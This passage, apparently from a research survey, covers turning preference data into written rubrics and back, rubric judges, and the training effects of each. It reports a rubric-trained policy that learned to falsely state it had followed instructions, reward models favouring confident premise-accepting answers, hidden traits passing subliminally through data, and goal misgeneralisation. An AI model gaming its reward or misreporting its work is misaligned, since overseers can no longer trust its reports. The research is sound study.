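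Judging each criterion separately has other advantages. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgments to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others. A warm, well-organised reply to a worried parent might benefit from such an effect. An overall score also doesn't show how many points the judge took off for a dose. Developers could get some of the benefits of both approaches by using a separate verdict as a gate for each constraint and one overall score for everything else, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

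## Turning comparisons and reward models into written criteria

Somebody has to write a rubric before a gate or a weighted sum can use it. Developers who already have a large set of comparisons, or a reward model fitted to one, can try to extract the criteria from those. The conversion can't recover information that is missing from the comparisons, so anything extra in the criteria comes from the language model that writes them. The difficulty is telling the annotators' standards apart from that model's own.

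### Propose, merge, test, keep

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, set out a procedure that later methods vary. Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, starts from a written list of principles (a constitution), which a language model uses to choose between answers. Findeis and colleagues start from the choices and look for the list. If $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that language model $M$ makes when it reads constitution $c$, they want

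$$\max_c \ \text{agreement}(p_o,\, p_M(c)) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ principles in } c,$$

where $n$ is usually five. They approximate this in four stages:

1. A language model reads one comparison at a time and proposes principles that would explain the choice. For the fever pair, it might propose "select the answer that sends the baby to a doctor", "select the answer that gives no dose" and "select the longer answer".
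2. A clustering algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one at random from each group.
3. The language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison and answers "first", "second" or "not relevant".
4. The method drops principles that lower agreement or are relevant to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top $n$.

The 10% threshold removes principles that fit only a few odd cases, but it would also remove the ban on doses. Hardly any pairs in a dataset of general conversations involve a dose, so the ban would fall below the threshold even if annotators had enforced it every time.

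Agreement with the labels alone is a poor measure of what the principles contribute, because a judge can reproduce some labels without them. Findeis and colleagues therefore also tested labels that a judge wouldn't reproduce on its own. They reversed the human labels in AlpacaEval, a set of general comparisons, and created a dataset of arbitrary preferences, such as cats over dogs.

| Labels | Agreement without principles | Agreement with principles |
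|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary preferences | 38% | 87% |
| AlpacaEval | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval, labels reversed | 27% | 66% |

The two AlpacaEval rows use 65 held-out comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. The principles slightly reduced agreement with the ordinary labels but greatly increased it with the reversed ones, so they contain information from the data. But reversing GPT-4o's own verdicts scored 72%, so the principles helped less than the instruction "do the opposite" would have. The testing stage was essential, because agreement with the reversed labels fell to 41% when the researchers replaced it with a random selection of principles.

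Very different constitutions can also reproduce the same choices equally well. In three of six runs on the ordinary labels, the constitution included a principle that favoured verbose or redundant answers. Findeis and colleagues doubt that annotators consciously followed such a rule, and warn that a principle that predicts choices needn't have caused them. The principle is still worth knowing about because a reward model trained on the same data might learn it.

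### ARGO

OpenAI has applied the idea to its own reward models. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, trained a language model to write rubrics that make a judge behave like a given reward model. They call the method ARGO, for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. For each pair of answers, let $p$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the first answer being better, and let $q_c$ be the judge's probability after reading rubric $c$. ARGO looks for the rubric that minimises the average gap between the two,

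$$\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_c)\big],$$

using the same distance measure as the drift penalty.

Suppose the reward model gives the first fever answer a 94% chance of winning. A judge that also estimates 94% incurs no penalty. A judge that estimates 50% incurs a penalty of 0.47, and one that estimates 6% incurs 2.42. If the reward model's estimate is 50%, a judge that estimates 94% incurs a penalty of 0.74. The rubric therefore has to reproduce roughly how strong each preference is, which a single human vote doesn't record.

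In each round of training, the rubric writer produces several candidate rubrics, and a judge applies each one to a set of comparisons. A reinforcement-learning update then makes the writer more likely to produce the rubrics that agreed best with the reward model. Finally, ARGO reviews the attempts and rewrites the writer's prompt to reflect what worked.

Sodhi and colleagues ran this on two reward models. One came from the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT users (Population A), and the other from those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better (Population B). These are features of one of the best rubrics for each:

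| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Leading criteria | Addresses the request directly; supplies usable content such as code, lists or names | Delivers exactly what the user asked for, with few extras; is accurate |
| Position of accuracy | Fourth of eight | Second of six |
| Favours | Accepting the user's premise; a confident tone | Short refusals; one targeted question when something essential is missing |
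| Penalises | Caution; refusing to guess | Invented details; false claims of having done something, such as sending an email |

In Population A's rubric, usable content is "Highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". An answer that gives a dose in millilitres is more usable than one that doesn't, so a judge following this rubric might well prefer the fever answer with a dose. However, the two populations saw different prompts and answers, so differences between the people don't fully explain the differences between the rubrics.

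ARGO also exposed a gap in a reward model trained on human judgments of how web pages look. The model gave a higher score to the page with the stronger layout, even though some of that page's buttons were broken.

Early in training, the rubrics for Population B had gates, such as a cap on the overall score for any answer that gave instructions for causing harm. Later rubrics replaced the gates with percentage weights, giving safety 5% by default. The final ones also dropped most of the explicit weights and left the judge to combine the criteria. Agreement with the reward model rose at each stage. Sodhi and colleagues explain that gates are brittle and easy to misapply, which fits the earlier experiments with strict scoring. But ARGO rewards only agreement with a reward model, which has no gates. If the comparisons had already turned a constraint into a trade-off, nothing in ARGO's training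 would favor restoring it as a constraint in the rubric.

### What the criteria leave unexplained

For Population A, ARGO's final rubrics were about 76% accurate on held-out pairs when fitted to the reward model's scores, and about 64% accurate when fitted to users' raw choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model provides a cleaner target because it smooths out noise in the choices. This is plausible, but they don't specify which labels they used to measure accuracy in each case. If they used labels from the reward model for both, the rubrics fitted to its scores had an advantage.

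If each kind of rubric was scored against the kind of label it was fitted to, noise alone could produce the gap between their scores. Suppose a rubric matches the reward model on 76% of pairs, the reward model matches individual users on 77%, and the mismatches are independent. The rubric and a user then make the same choice when both agree with the reward model or both disagree with it, which happens on $0.76 \times 0.77 + 0.24 \times 0.23$, or 64%, of pairs. So the same rubric could score 76% against the reward model and 64% against users.

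That still leaves about 24% of the reward model's rankings unexplained. Random mistakes by individual users can't account for much of that 24%, because fitting the reward model averages many of them out. Some of the disagreements are probably near-ties, where the reward model scores two answers almost the same and their order means little. Others may come from using a single rubric for every prompt, which Sodhi and colleagues call too coarse when prompts vary a lot. A sales report and a legal document need different criteria, and people could state both sets.

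Judges also make mistakes when the criteria are good. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 difficult comparisons and had experts write a rubric for each prompt. Even with these rubrics, the best judge chose the wrong answer about 15% of the time. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

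Some of this error comes from inconsistent scoring. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, built ReVeR, a small reward model that writes a rubric for each prompt and scores each answer separately against it. Judging every answer five times and averaging the scores raised its mean accuracy across eleven tests from 68.1% to 73.5%, which removed about a sixth of its errors without improving the criteria.

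The rest may include standards that nobody can put into words, like those of the lawyers who ranked legal answers far better by comparing them than by scoring them with rubrics. None of these experiments measures how large that part is. A first step would be to train a new reward model only on the pairs that the rubric gets wrong. If it predicted the choices in other such pairs, the errors would have a pattern that the rubric and judge were missing. Otherwise, the errors would more likely be noise. A pattern could still come from a consistent bias in the judge, so somebody would have to read the examples.

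### What the filter throws away

Several projects use extracted criteria as training data for models that write rubrics. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed a language model a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers and asked for criteria that separate the two answers. The same model then judged the pair using its own rubric, and the researchers discarded the case if it picked the rejected answer.

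In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) apply the same filter but prepare the criteria more carefully. A language model first analyses each answer, quoting passages that support its analysis, and then writes a rubric from the differences between the answers. With an untrained eight-billion-parameter judge, average accuracy on three tests was 76.4% without a rubric, 79.0% with rubrics from a generator trained on criteria written in one step, and 85.8% with the full method. But the rubric generator reads both answers before it writes, so its criteria can fit that particular pair, which makes them more useful for explaining a choice than for setting a standard in advance.

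In ReVeR, a language model writes the rubric from the prompt alone and scores the two answers in separate sessions. Liu and Wang use the original preference label only afterwards, to select the cases where the preferred answer scored higher. They kept 73.2% of the 41,388 comparisons. Among the rejected cases, the preferred answer scored lower in 74.2%, the two answers tied in 19.5%, and the output was invalid in 6.3%.

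The pass rate was 83.1% for UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, and 67.9% for HelpSteer3, whose labels come from people. The filter therefore discarded human judgments almost twice as often as GPT-4's. People may have made more mistakes, or they may have had reasons that a language model didn't write down. The datasets also have different prompts, which may explain some of the gap.

A pass rate can't distinguish these explanations. Here are two invented datasets:

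| Kind of comparison | Chance of passing | Share in dataset 1 | Share in dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, reason easy to state | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Correct label, reason hard to state | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Wrong label | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Overall pass rate | | 74% | 74% |

In dataset 1, the filter does what its designers intend. In dataset 2, it reduces the share of wrong labels from 10% to about 1%, but it discards half of the comparisons whose reasons are hard to state. The other half pass because their criteria happen to favour the right answer, even though those criteria don't describe why people chose it. A rubric writer trained on those cases would learn the wrong reasons, and nothing in the filtered data would show it.

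Selecting for agreement can also remove constraints that are easy to state. After training ReVeR's rubric writer on the filtered data, Liu and Wang trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding each rubric that made the judge prefer the right answer. Average accuracy rose by one point, to 69.1%, but the rubrics became less like the ones experts had written for the same prompts. On instruction-following prompts, a combined measure of coverage and precision fell from 46.3 to 38.1, and the share of criteria that were hard rules fell from 66.1% to 52.5%. The expert criteria that disappeared included requirements to write entirely in Spanish or entirely in capital letters, and general qualities such as accuracy replaced them.

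This follows from the reward, which gives nothing for a tie. If both answers are in Spanish, the language rule can't separate them, but a criterion such as "clear", scored from 0 to 100, almost always produces some difference. In the fever task, a rubric writer trained this way would get no credit for the rule against giving doses on any pair where neither answer gave one.

### Seventy comparisons

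Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for extracted criteria in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*. They conclude that human preferences depend on a small set of criteria and that further data mostly repeats them. Their method, Auto-Rubric, writes criteria for one comparison at a time and revises them up to ten times, until a judge using them picks the preferred answer. It then selects a varied subset of them. After 70 comparisons it had about 60 criteria, which it grouped under five headings.

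The method decides when to stop by the coding rate, a measure of how varied the criteria are. A separate model turns each criterion into a list of numbers, and these lists form the columns of a matrix $E$. For a set of $m$ criteria,

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\!\Big(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 m}E^\top E\Big),$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If every list has length one, a single criterion gives $C = 0.80$. Adding an exact duplicate leaves it at 0.80, and adding a completely unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The method stops when new criteria no longer raise $C$ enough. That shows that the new criteria resemble the old ones in meaning, but not that the old ones explain most people's choices.

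The evidence about choices comes from tests of reward models. These are scores on RewardBench 2, with the same eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, as the judge in the first four rows:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without criteria | 74.4% |
| Judge with a hand-written general prompt | 78.9% |
| Judge with Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.7% |
| Judge with Auto-Rubric | 80.9% |
| Trained reward model (Skywork-V2), also built on Qwen3-8B | 78.2% |
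| Trained reward model (Skywork-V2), built on Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5% |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that Auto-Rubric beat a reward model trained on 26 million comparisons. The hand-written prompt, which used no comparisons, also beat that reward model. Most of the accuracy came from the judge itself, and with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4, the criteria raised the score only from 86.7% to 86.9%.

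They also extracted criteria from HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback, and the two sets performed about equally well, averaging 84.6% and 84.4% over four tests. They present this as evidence of robustness. It could just as well mean that the criteria describe what a language model considers good in general and retain little that was specific to either group of annotators.

*RubricBench* is a much harder test. Many of its pairs have a rejected answer that looks better because it is longer, better formatted or more confident. The experts wrote their criteria from the prompt alone, without seeing the answers. These are the accuracies of several judges, which differ between columns only in the rubric:

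| Judge | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Auto-Rubric scored 56.8% in this test with Gemini 3 Flash, almost the same as with no rubric. It covered 40.4% of the human criteria, and 76.2% of its own criteria matched none of them. It wrote an average of 13 criteria per prompt here, so the result doesn't directly test the 60 criteria extracted from 70 comparisons. The two studies are still compatible, because general criteria are enough when one answer is better in most respects, but when the worse answer is more polished, the judge needs the specific requirement that answer breaks.

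Sampling more generated rubrics didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% however many it used, but reached 75.4% with only two human criteria per prompt.

Poor criteria can reverse a correct judgment. One user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge rejected the answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3%. On safety prompts, DeepSeek's accuracy was 33.8% without a rubric, 31.3% with a generated one and 95.0% with a human one. In research on a reward-modelling method called C2, poor rubrics also misled a judge.

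A method called OnlineRubrics draws new criteria from comparisons during training. This could catch faults that appear only after the policy has started to exploit the original rubric. The method still depends on a language model to identify the right difference between two answers.

### Explaining, replacing and correcting a reward model

The evidence is strongest for using extracted criteria as an aid to explanation. They reduce many comparisons to a short list of hypotheses, such as Population A's preference for answers that accept the user's premise, which developers can then check by editing answers and seeing how the score changes. But a rubric that matches a reward model describes what the model learned, not what any of the annotators intended. What it learned includes biases from its base model and whatever compromise Borda count produced among annotators who disagreed.

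Extracted criteria do well on average quality when they replace a reward model. Xie and colleagues used Auto-Rubric to label comparisons and trained a policy on them. This policy won 54.2% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard conversation test, while a policy trained with a Skywork reward model won 55.1%. After correction for style, the Auto-Rubric policy won 57.0% and the Skywork policy 50.3%.

However, accuracy at predicting choices doesn't guarantee a good replacement. Liu and Wang compared two earlier rubric-based models, one from *OpenRubrics* and a successor called Rubric-ARM. Rubric-ARM predicted preferences better, at 66.3% against 63.9%, but the policy trained with it by reinforcement learning averaged only 51.8 on their tests, compared with 55.1 for the policy trained with the earlier model and 53.9 for the untrained policy. The policy trained with Rubric-ARM had learned to end some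 answers by stating that it had followed the instructions, which it did in 56 of 541 answers, compared with one before training. Those instructions included word limits and formats that a program could check.

There is little evidence that developers can correct a reward model by editing its written criteria. If a developer deletes the line about accepting the user's premise and trains against the edited rubric, the remaining lines may still reward the same behaviour. *CDRRM* randomly removed a few criteria from each rubric in an existing dataset and retrained a judge, and the judge's accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points. The paper interprets this as a sign of redundancy, which would make an unwanted preference hard to delete.

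Adding what is missing looks more promising, given how much the human criteria helped on *RubricBench*. A developer could extract the general criteria and add the ban on doses by hand. Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear whether edits to a rubric carry over to the trained policy. They call for experiments that edit a learned rubric, train against the edited version, and measure whether the targeted behaviour shifts without new faults.

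## Turning written criteria into labels, scores and examples

Developers also convert written criteria into the labels and scores that training uses. The criteria are more detailed than the labels and scores, so the information lost in the conversion is easy to count.

Suppose a judge checks an answer against ten yes-or-no criteria. The verdicts can form $2^{10}$, or 1,024, patterns, which take 10 bits to record. If each criterion is worth one point, the total is a whole number from 0 to 10. It has 11 possible values, so it carries at most 3.5 bits ($\log_2 11$). A label that records which of two answers has the higher total carries at most 1 bit, even though it depends on 20 verdicts.

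Unequal weights preserve more information about the individual verdicts than equal weights do. The fever rubric's five verdicts can form 32 patterns, which its weights reduce to 18 different totals. Weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would give every pattern its own total, but each criterion would then outweigh all the lighter ones combined, which specifiers rarely want.

Many labels together recover some of the lost information, because pairs that differ on several criteria show how the combined weights of those criteria compare. But labels cover only sampled answers. If a model gives a dose in one answer out of a thousand, 10,000 pairs contain about 20 such answers, and most of these probably also differ in other ways from the answers they are paired with.

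### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, is the best-known early example. Its developers had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers in light of written principles, then trained it to imitate the rewritten versions. This model produced pairs of answers, and a language model judged each pair against one principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The developers fitted a reward model, which they called a preference model, to these judgments and to human comparisons of helpfulness. They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

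Applying one principle at a time can erase the priorities among them. Suppose one of the 16 principles is a ban on giving doses, and one answer in a pair gives a dose. The judge applies the ban to this pair only one time in 16. If the other principles favour the answer with the dose 60% of the time, that answer wins 56% of the labels even though it breaks the ban. The labels were probabilities instead of plain choices, which preserved some information about how clear each case was, but not about which principle mattered most.

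The preference model's input doesn't include the principle the judge applied, so that principle is a hidden context in Siththaranjan and colleagues' sense. Fitting the preference model and training the assistant against it can add further errors. If the finished assistant gives a dose, the cause could be a vague principle, a misreading by the judge, a poor fit or over-optimisation, and we can't tell which from the assistant's answers alone.

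Newer methods skip some of these steps. Rubric-based reinforcement learning needs neither stored comparisons nor a preference model. Anthropic has also used its constitution to produce examples directly, as in the rewriting step of *Teaching Claude Why*.

### Cheaper copies of the judge

Applying every criterion to every answer takes a lot of computation, so some developers train a system that needs less of it to reproduce the judge's verdicts. In Xie and colleagues' study of small language models as rubric judges, a small language model reads the question, the answer and one criterion. A simple classifier, called a probe, then predicts the verdict from the model's activations at the last token. The researchers trained only the probe, using GPT-4o's verdicts as labels.

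They measured agreement with GPT-4o by macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and is 1 when agreement is perfect. On science answers, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.835 with the probe but 0.443 when it wrote out its verdicts, so it evidently computes information about the criteria that its written verdicts don't reflect.

The probe was less reliable on unfamiliar material. Xie and colleagues doubled the test set by adding answers from two other models, and the score fell to 0.741. Half of the answers were still the original ones, so the probe presumably did even worse on the new half. In a separate test, a probe trained on science criteria scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine. Some errors were on easy cases, such as rejecting a physics answer for lacking a wavefunction of the right form when the answer explicitly stated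 one.

Closer agreement with GPT-4o didn't mean better training. Xie and colleagues used each judge to train the same policy, which started with a rubric score of 0.232:

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
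| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The probes used in training learned from fewer GPT-4o labels than those in the middle column. The largest probe gave nearly the same high score to every answer in each group the researchers examined, so GRPO had little to learn from. This fits Razin and colleagues' theorem about low reward variance. The final scores come from only 100 questions, and the 1.7-billion probe's lead over the 4-billion one is within the margin of error.

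GPT-4o's verdicts stand in for human judgment. On a related set of general tasks, humans agreed with 90.9% of its verdicts, weighted by importance, and the disagreements were mostly about softer qualities such as clarity and completeness. The probe's scores measure how closely the probe matches GPT-4o rather than what the rubric's writers meant.

Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, used ordinary code to judge answers. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short Python programs based on ten general criteria, such as relevance and clarity. Each program scores an answer, and a committee of the 8 to 21 most accurate programs votes on which of two answers is better. Across five preference datasets, the committees matched the reference labels 78.1% of the time. A 13-billion-parameter language model matched them 79.7% of the time but ran 47 times more slowly, and GPT-4.1 matched them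 87.7% of the time.

The committees' accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 88.8% across datasets. They did best on the two datasets that GPT-4 had labelled and worse on the three with human judgments. GPT-4.1 also did worse on those three, so noise in the human labels may explain part of the gap.

The programs look for features that tend to accompany good answers, such as words shared with the question. They can't check facts or follow an argument, and Huang and colleagues warn that they may fail on complex reasoning. One of the ten criteria rewards precise numbers and actionable details, so a program based on it might well give a higher score to the fever answer that states a dose. But a program could enforce the ban on doses fairly well by searching for a number followed by "ml" or "mg".

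Developers can read and correct such code. Huang and colleagues had a coding agent remove unwanted bonuses, such as points for bulleted lists. Adding decorative formatting to one of two equally good answers changed the committee's verdict in 23.1% of cases before the edit and 13.7% after it. The verdicts became more stable, but they did not become less favourable to formatting, since the formatted answer's share of wins rose from 48.9% to 53.3%.

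A judge that takes little compute can also pass difficult cases to a better one. When Huang and colleagues sent the third of cases where the programs' verdicts were least certain to a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy reached 80.0%, higher than the programs or the model achieved alone.

### A teacher that can read the rubric

A total score doesn't tell the learner which part of an answer lost the points. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, avoid the total with rubric-conditioned self-distillation, a version of which lowered both coverage and appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The student sees only the question $x$ and writes an answer $y$, while the teacher, a copy of the same model, also has the rubric $r$. At every position in the student's answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the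 student's probabilities towards them by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, r, y_{<t})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

where $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's distributions.

Suppose the student has written "You can give" and assigns a 40% probability to a number coming next. The teacher, whose prompt bans doses, might assign it 1%. Training then corrects the student at the word where the answer goes wrong. GRPO would instead make every word of a low-scoring answer less likely, including the good advice before the dose.

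Gu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, mostly on science questions. They also gave the teacher deliberately poor rubrics. These are average scores on six benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 65.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, judge with a reference answer | 69.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, judge with a rubric | 69.6 |
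| Self-distillation, teacher with a reference answer | 69.7 |
| Self-distillation, teacher with a rubric | 70.6 |
| The same, half of the rubric removed | 70.2 |
| The same, rubric from a different question | 70.0 |
| The same, one general rubric for all questions | 69.9 |

The teacher with the correct rubric produced the best average and needed 100 training steps, compared with 500 for reinforcement learning. But a rubric from a different question produced 87% of that gain, so most of the improvement can't come from criteria specific to the question.

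Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher may use the reference answer to make up for a bad rubric. But the teacher sees only the question and the rubric at this stage of the method as they define it. Perhaps any checklist in the prompt makes the teacher reason more carefully, and the student picks up that general habit.

The student also can't learn a criterion that it can't predict from the question. If similar prompts come with different rubrics, the loss is lowest when the student matches the average of the teacher's probabilities. Suppose nine in ten rubrics for questions about feverish babies ban stating a dose, and the teacher's probability for a number is 1% under the ban and 41% without it. The student's best probability is then 5%, whether or not the ban applies.

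A model wrote the rubrics from the question alone, and this conversion also loses information. For one chemistry problem, the reference rubric requires a final volume of 133.04 cm³. The generated rubric requires an accurate volume but doesn't give the value, so anyone using it has to solve the problem first.

### Traits that no criterion mentions

Converted data can also contain something that nobody intended. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case they called subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, which started from the same base model, on the remaining outputs. The student never saw the instruction, but it often came to name the owl as its favourite animal.

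One proposed explanation is that the student learns an internal substitute for the teacher's instruction. The instruction makes the teacher slightly more likely to produce some numbers. A student with the same starting parameters can fit those numbers by reproducing the instruction's effect on the network, which includes the preference for owls.

Researchers have disagreed about when this happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that limits how training can change a model. LoRA's rank is the number of directions in which each part of the model can change. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and absent when training could change every parameter freely.

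*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the intermediate peak came from using the same learning rate at every rank. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the lowest rank gave the strongest transfer. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times did not work as well as adding new examples.

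The trait may also appear only in some contexts. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using the student's default system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation). When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. Without a system prompt, it did so in 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. A safety test that doesn't use the training prompt could easily miss such a trait.

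Transfer is much stronger when the teacher and learner share a base model, but Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer when they don't. Transfer between different models is easier when the teacher writes ordinary answers instead of numbers, probably because the text contains faint clues that a careful reader can often find.

Preference labels can pass on a judge's trait even if the judge writes none of the text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write five number sequences for each prompt. The judge was a copy of the same model, and they scored each sequence by how much an instruction to love a particular animal raised the probability the judge assigned to it. They then trained the student to prefer the highest-scoring sequence over the lowest. The student's preference for the animal rose, and reversing the labels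 lowered it. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

Magistrali and colleagues describe this as a channel of one bit per comparison. But the judge's scores also determined which two of the five sequences to compare. Choosing a winner and a loser from five sequences has 20 possible outcomes, so each choice can convey up to 4.3 bits. Feng and colleagues transferred a preference for owls through selection alone, by picking suitable pairs from existing preference datasets without changing any answer or label.

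In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect when a judge's scores served as the reward in GRPO. Students wrote invented syllables or numbers, and the researchers compared runs whose judges preferred different animals. They detected transfer in 17 of 46 valid settings. The effects were small, and in several settings the animals the student named hardly changed. The transfer disappeared when they removed the difference between the two judges' rewards, and judges from a different model family produced no detectable transfer. Judges that favoured undesirable styles, such as rudeness, also influenced students' answers.

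In both studies, the judge's score depended on the probability it assigned to the text, whereas a rubric judge assesses text against stated criteria. Magistrali and colleagues ran only preliminary tests of judges that write out their choices, so it remains unclear how much of a trait could pass through ordinary rubric grading.

### Keeping the criteria beside the data

Developers can check converted data more easily if they store it with the source criteria, the verdict on each criterion and the name of the judge. If a label favours the fever answer that gives a dose, they can see from the verdicts whether the judge missed the dose or other criteria outweighed the ban. If the specifiers later change the ban's weight, they can recalculate the labels without having the judge reread every answer.

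Even a small check against the source can reveal omissions. To build one of their test sets, Xie and colleagues compressed existing rubrics into a fixed form with six criteria, then compared 50 of the results with the originals. In 47 cases, the short version kept the main intent. The other three had each dropped a requirement. One original rubric, for a browser game in the style of *Rocket League*, required the game's core interactive mechanics, but the short version didn't mention them. Someone who read only the short version would have had no reason to suspect the omission.

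The same comparison is worth repeating during training, with a stronger judge or a person grading a sample of the policy's recent answers against the original criteria. But this won't reveal a hidden preference for owls, because a list of numbers can satisfy every line of its rubric and still pass on the preference. Developers can find it only by testing the trained model, including under the system prompt they used in training.

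## What the learner already expects

The same number sequences can make one student model favour owls and leave another, with a different base model, almost unchanged, so what a dataset teaches depends partly on the learner. The general reason, according to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), is that logic alone doesn't require any relationship between the cases a learner has seen and those it hasn't, so every prediction about a new case depends on assumptions. These assumptions, which researchers call inductive bias, make up the learner's prior.

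A format keeps a constraint for a given learner if the rule the learner adopts from the data obeys the constraint in the situations where the learner will act. The data may also fit rules that break the constraint, as long as the learner doesn't adopt one of them. This condition is easier to satisfy than Skalse and colleagues' test, which requires every reward function compatible with the data to lead to the same result. But a different learner may adopt a rule that breaks the constraint, even with the same data. Reward models built on Llama and Gemma scored answers differently after training on the same comparisons, so a developer who moves a dataset to a new base model has to check the constraints again.

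The rule a learner adopts may not be the intended one. A fever assistant that avoided every number would obey the ban on doses, but it would fail to tell the parent to call 111.

### Two rules and one comparison

Bayes' theorem shows how the prior and the data combine. If $P(h)$ is the learner's initial belief in rule $h$, and $P(D \mid h)$ is the probability of seeing the data $D$ if that rule is right, then its belief after seeing the data is

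$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

Suppose a learner considers two rules: never state a dose, or state one when the parent asks. It initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the ban and 0.8 to the other rule. The specifiers then supply demonstrations in which no parent asks about medicine. Both rules predict these answers equally well, so the probabilities stay the same however many demonstrations they supply.

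Next, the specifiers add a comparison in which a parent asks for a dose and the annotator prefers the answer that declines to give one. Suppose an annotator would choose that answer with probability 0.9 if the ban is right and 0.1 if it isn't. The learner's belief in the ban becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69.$$

The comparison changes the belief because the two rules disagree about this case. A demonstration of the assistant declining such a request would also have helped.

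How much data a constraint needs depends on where the learner starts. This is the belief in the ban for three learners that see the same data:

| Data | Starts at 0.8 | Starts at 0.2 | Starts at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| One comparison added | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Two comparisons | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Three comparisons | over 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

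If each learner adopts the rule it finds most likely, the first learner keeps the ban after seeing only the demonstrations. To adopt the ban, the second learner also needs one comparison, and the third needs two. A learner that assigned the ban zero probability from the start would never adopt it.

The table assumes the verdicts are independent. Three verdicts on nearly identical pairs would count for less, because whatever misled one annotator could mislead the others. A probability of 0.69 may also not be enough for a constraint. If a learner picks a rule at random in proportion to its beliefs each time it answers, it would still answer 31% of the parents who ask with a dose.

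The calculation is a simplified model of training, since neural networks don't store a list of rules with a probability for each. But it separates the learner's prior expectations from how well each rule predicts the data, and a developer can change both.

### Underspecification and goal misgeneralisation

Researchers studied this problem before they trained assistants on preferences and rubrics. In 2020, a team at Google showed that models differing only in the random choices made during training could score equally well on ordinary tests but differently on harder ones, such as retinal photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera. "Underspecification" then became a common name for the problem.

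Goal misgeneralisation is a related failure, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In an example from the early 2020s, researchers trained an agent on a video game where the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "run to the end" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward couldn't determine which goal the agent learned.

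### Changing the prior with documents

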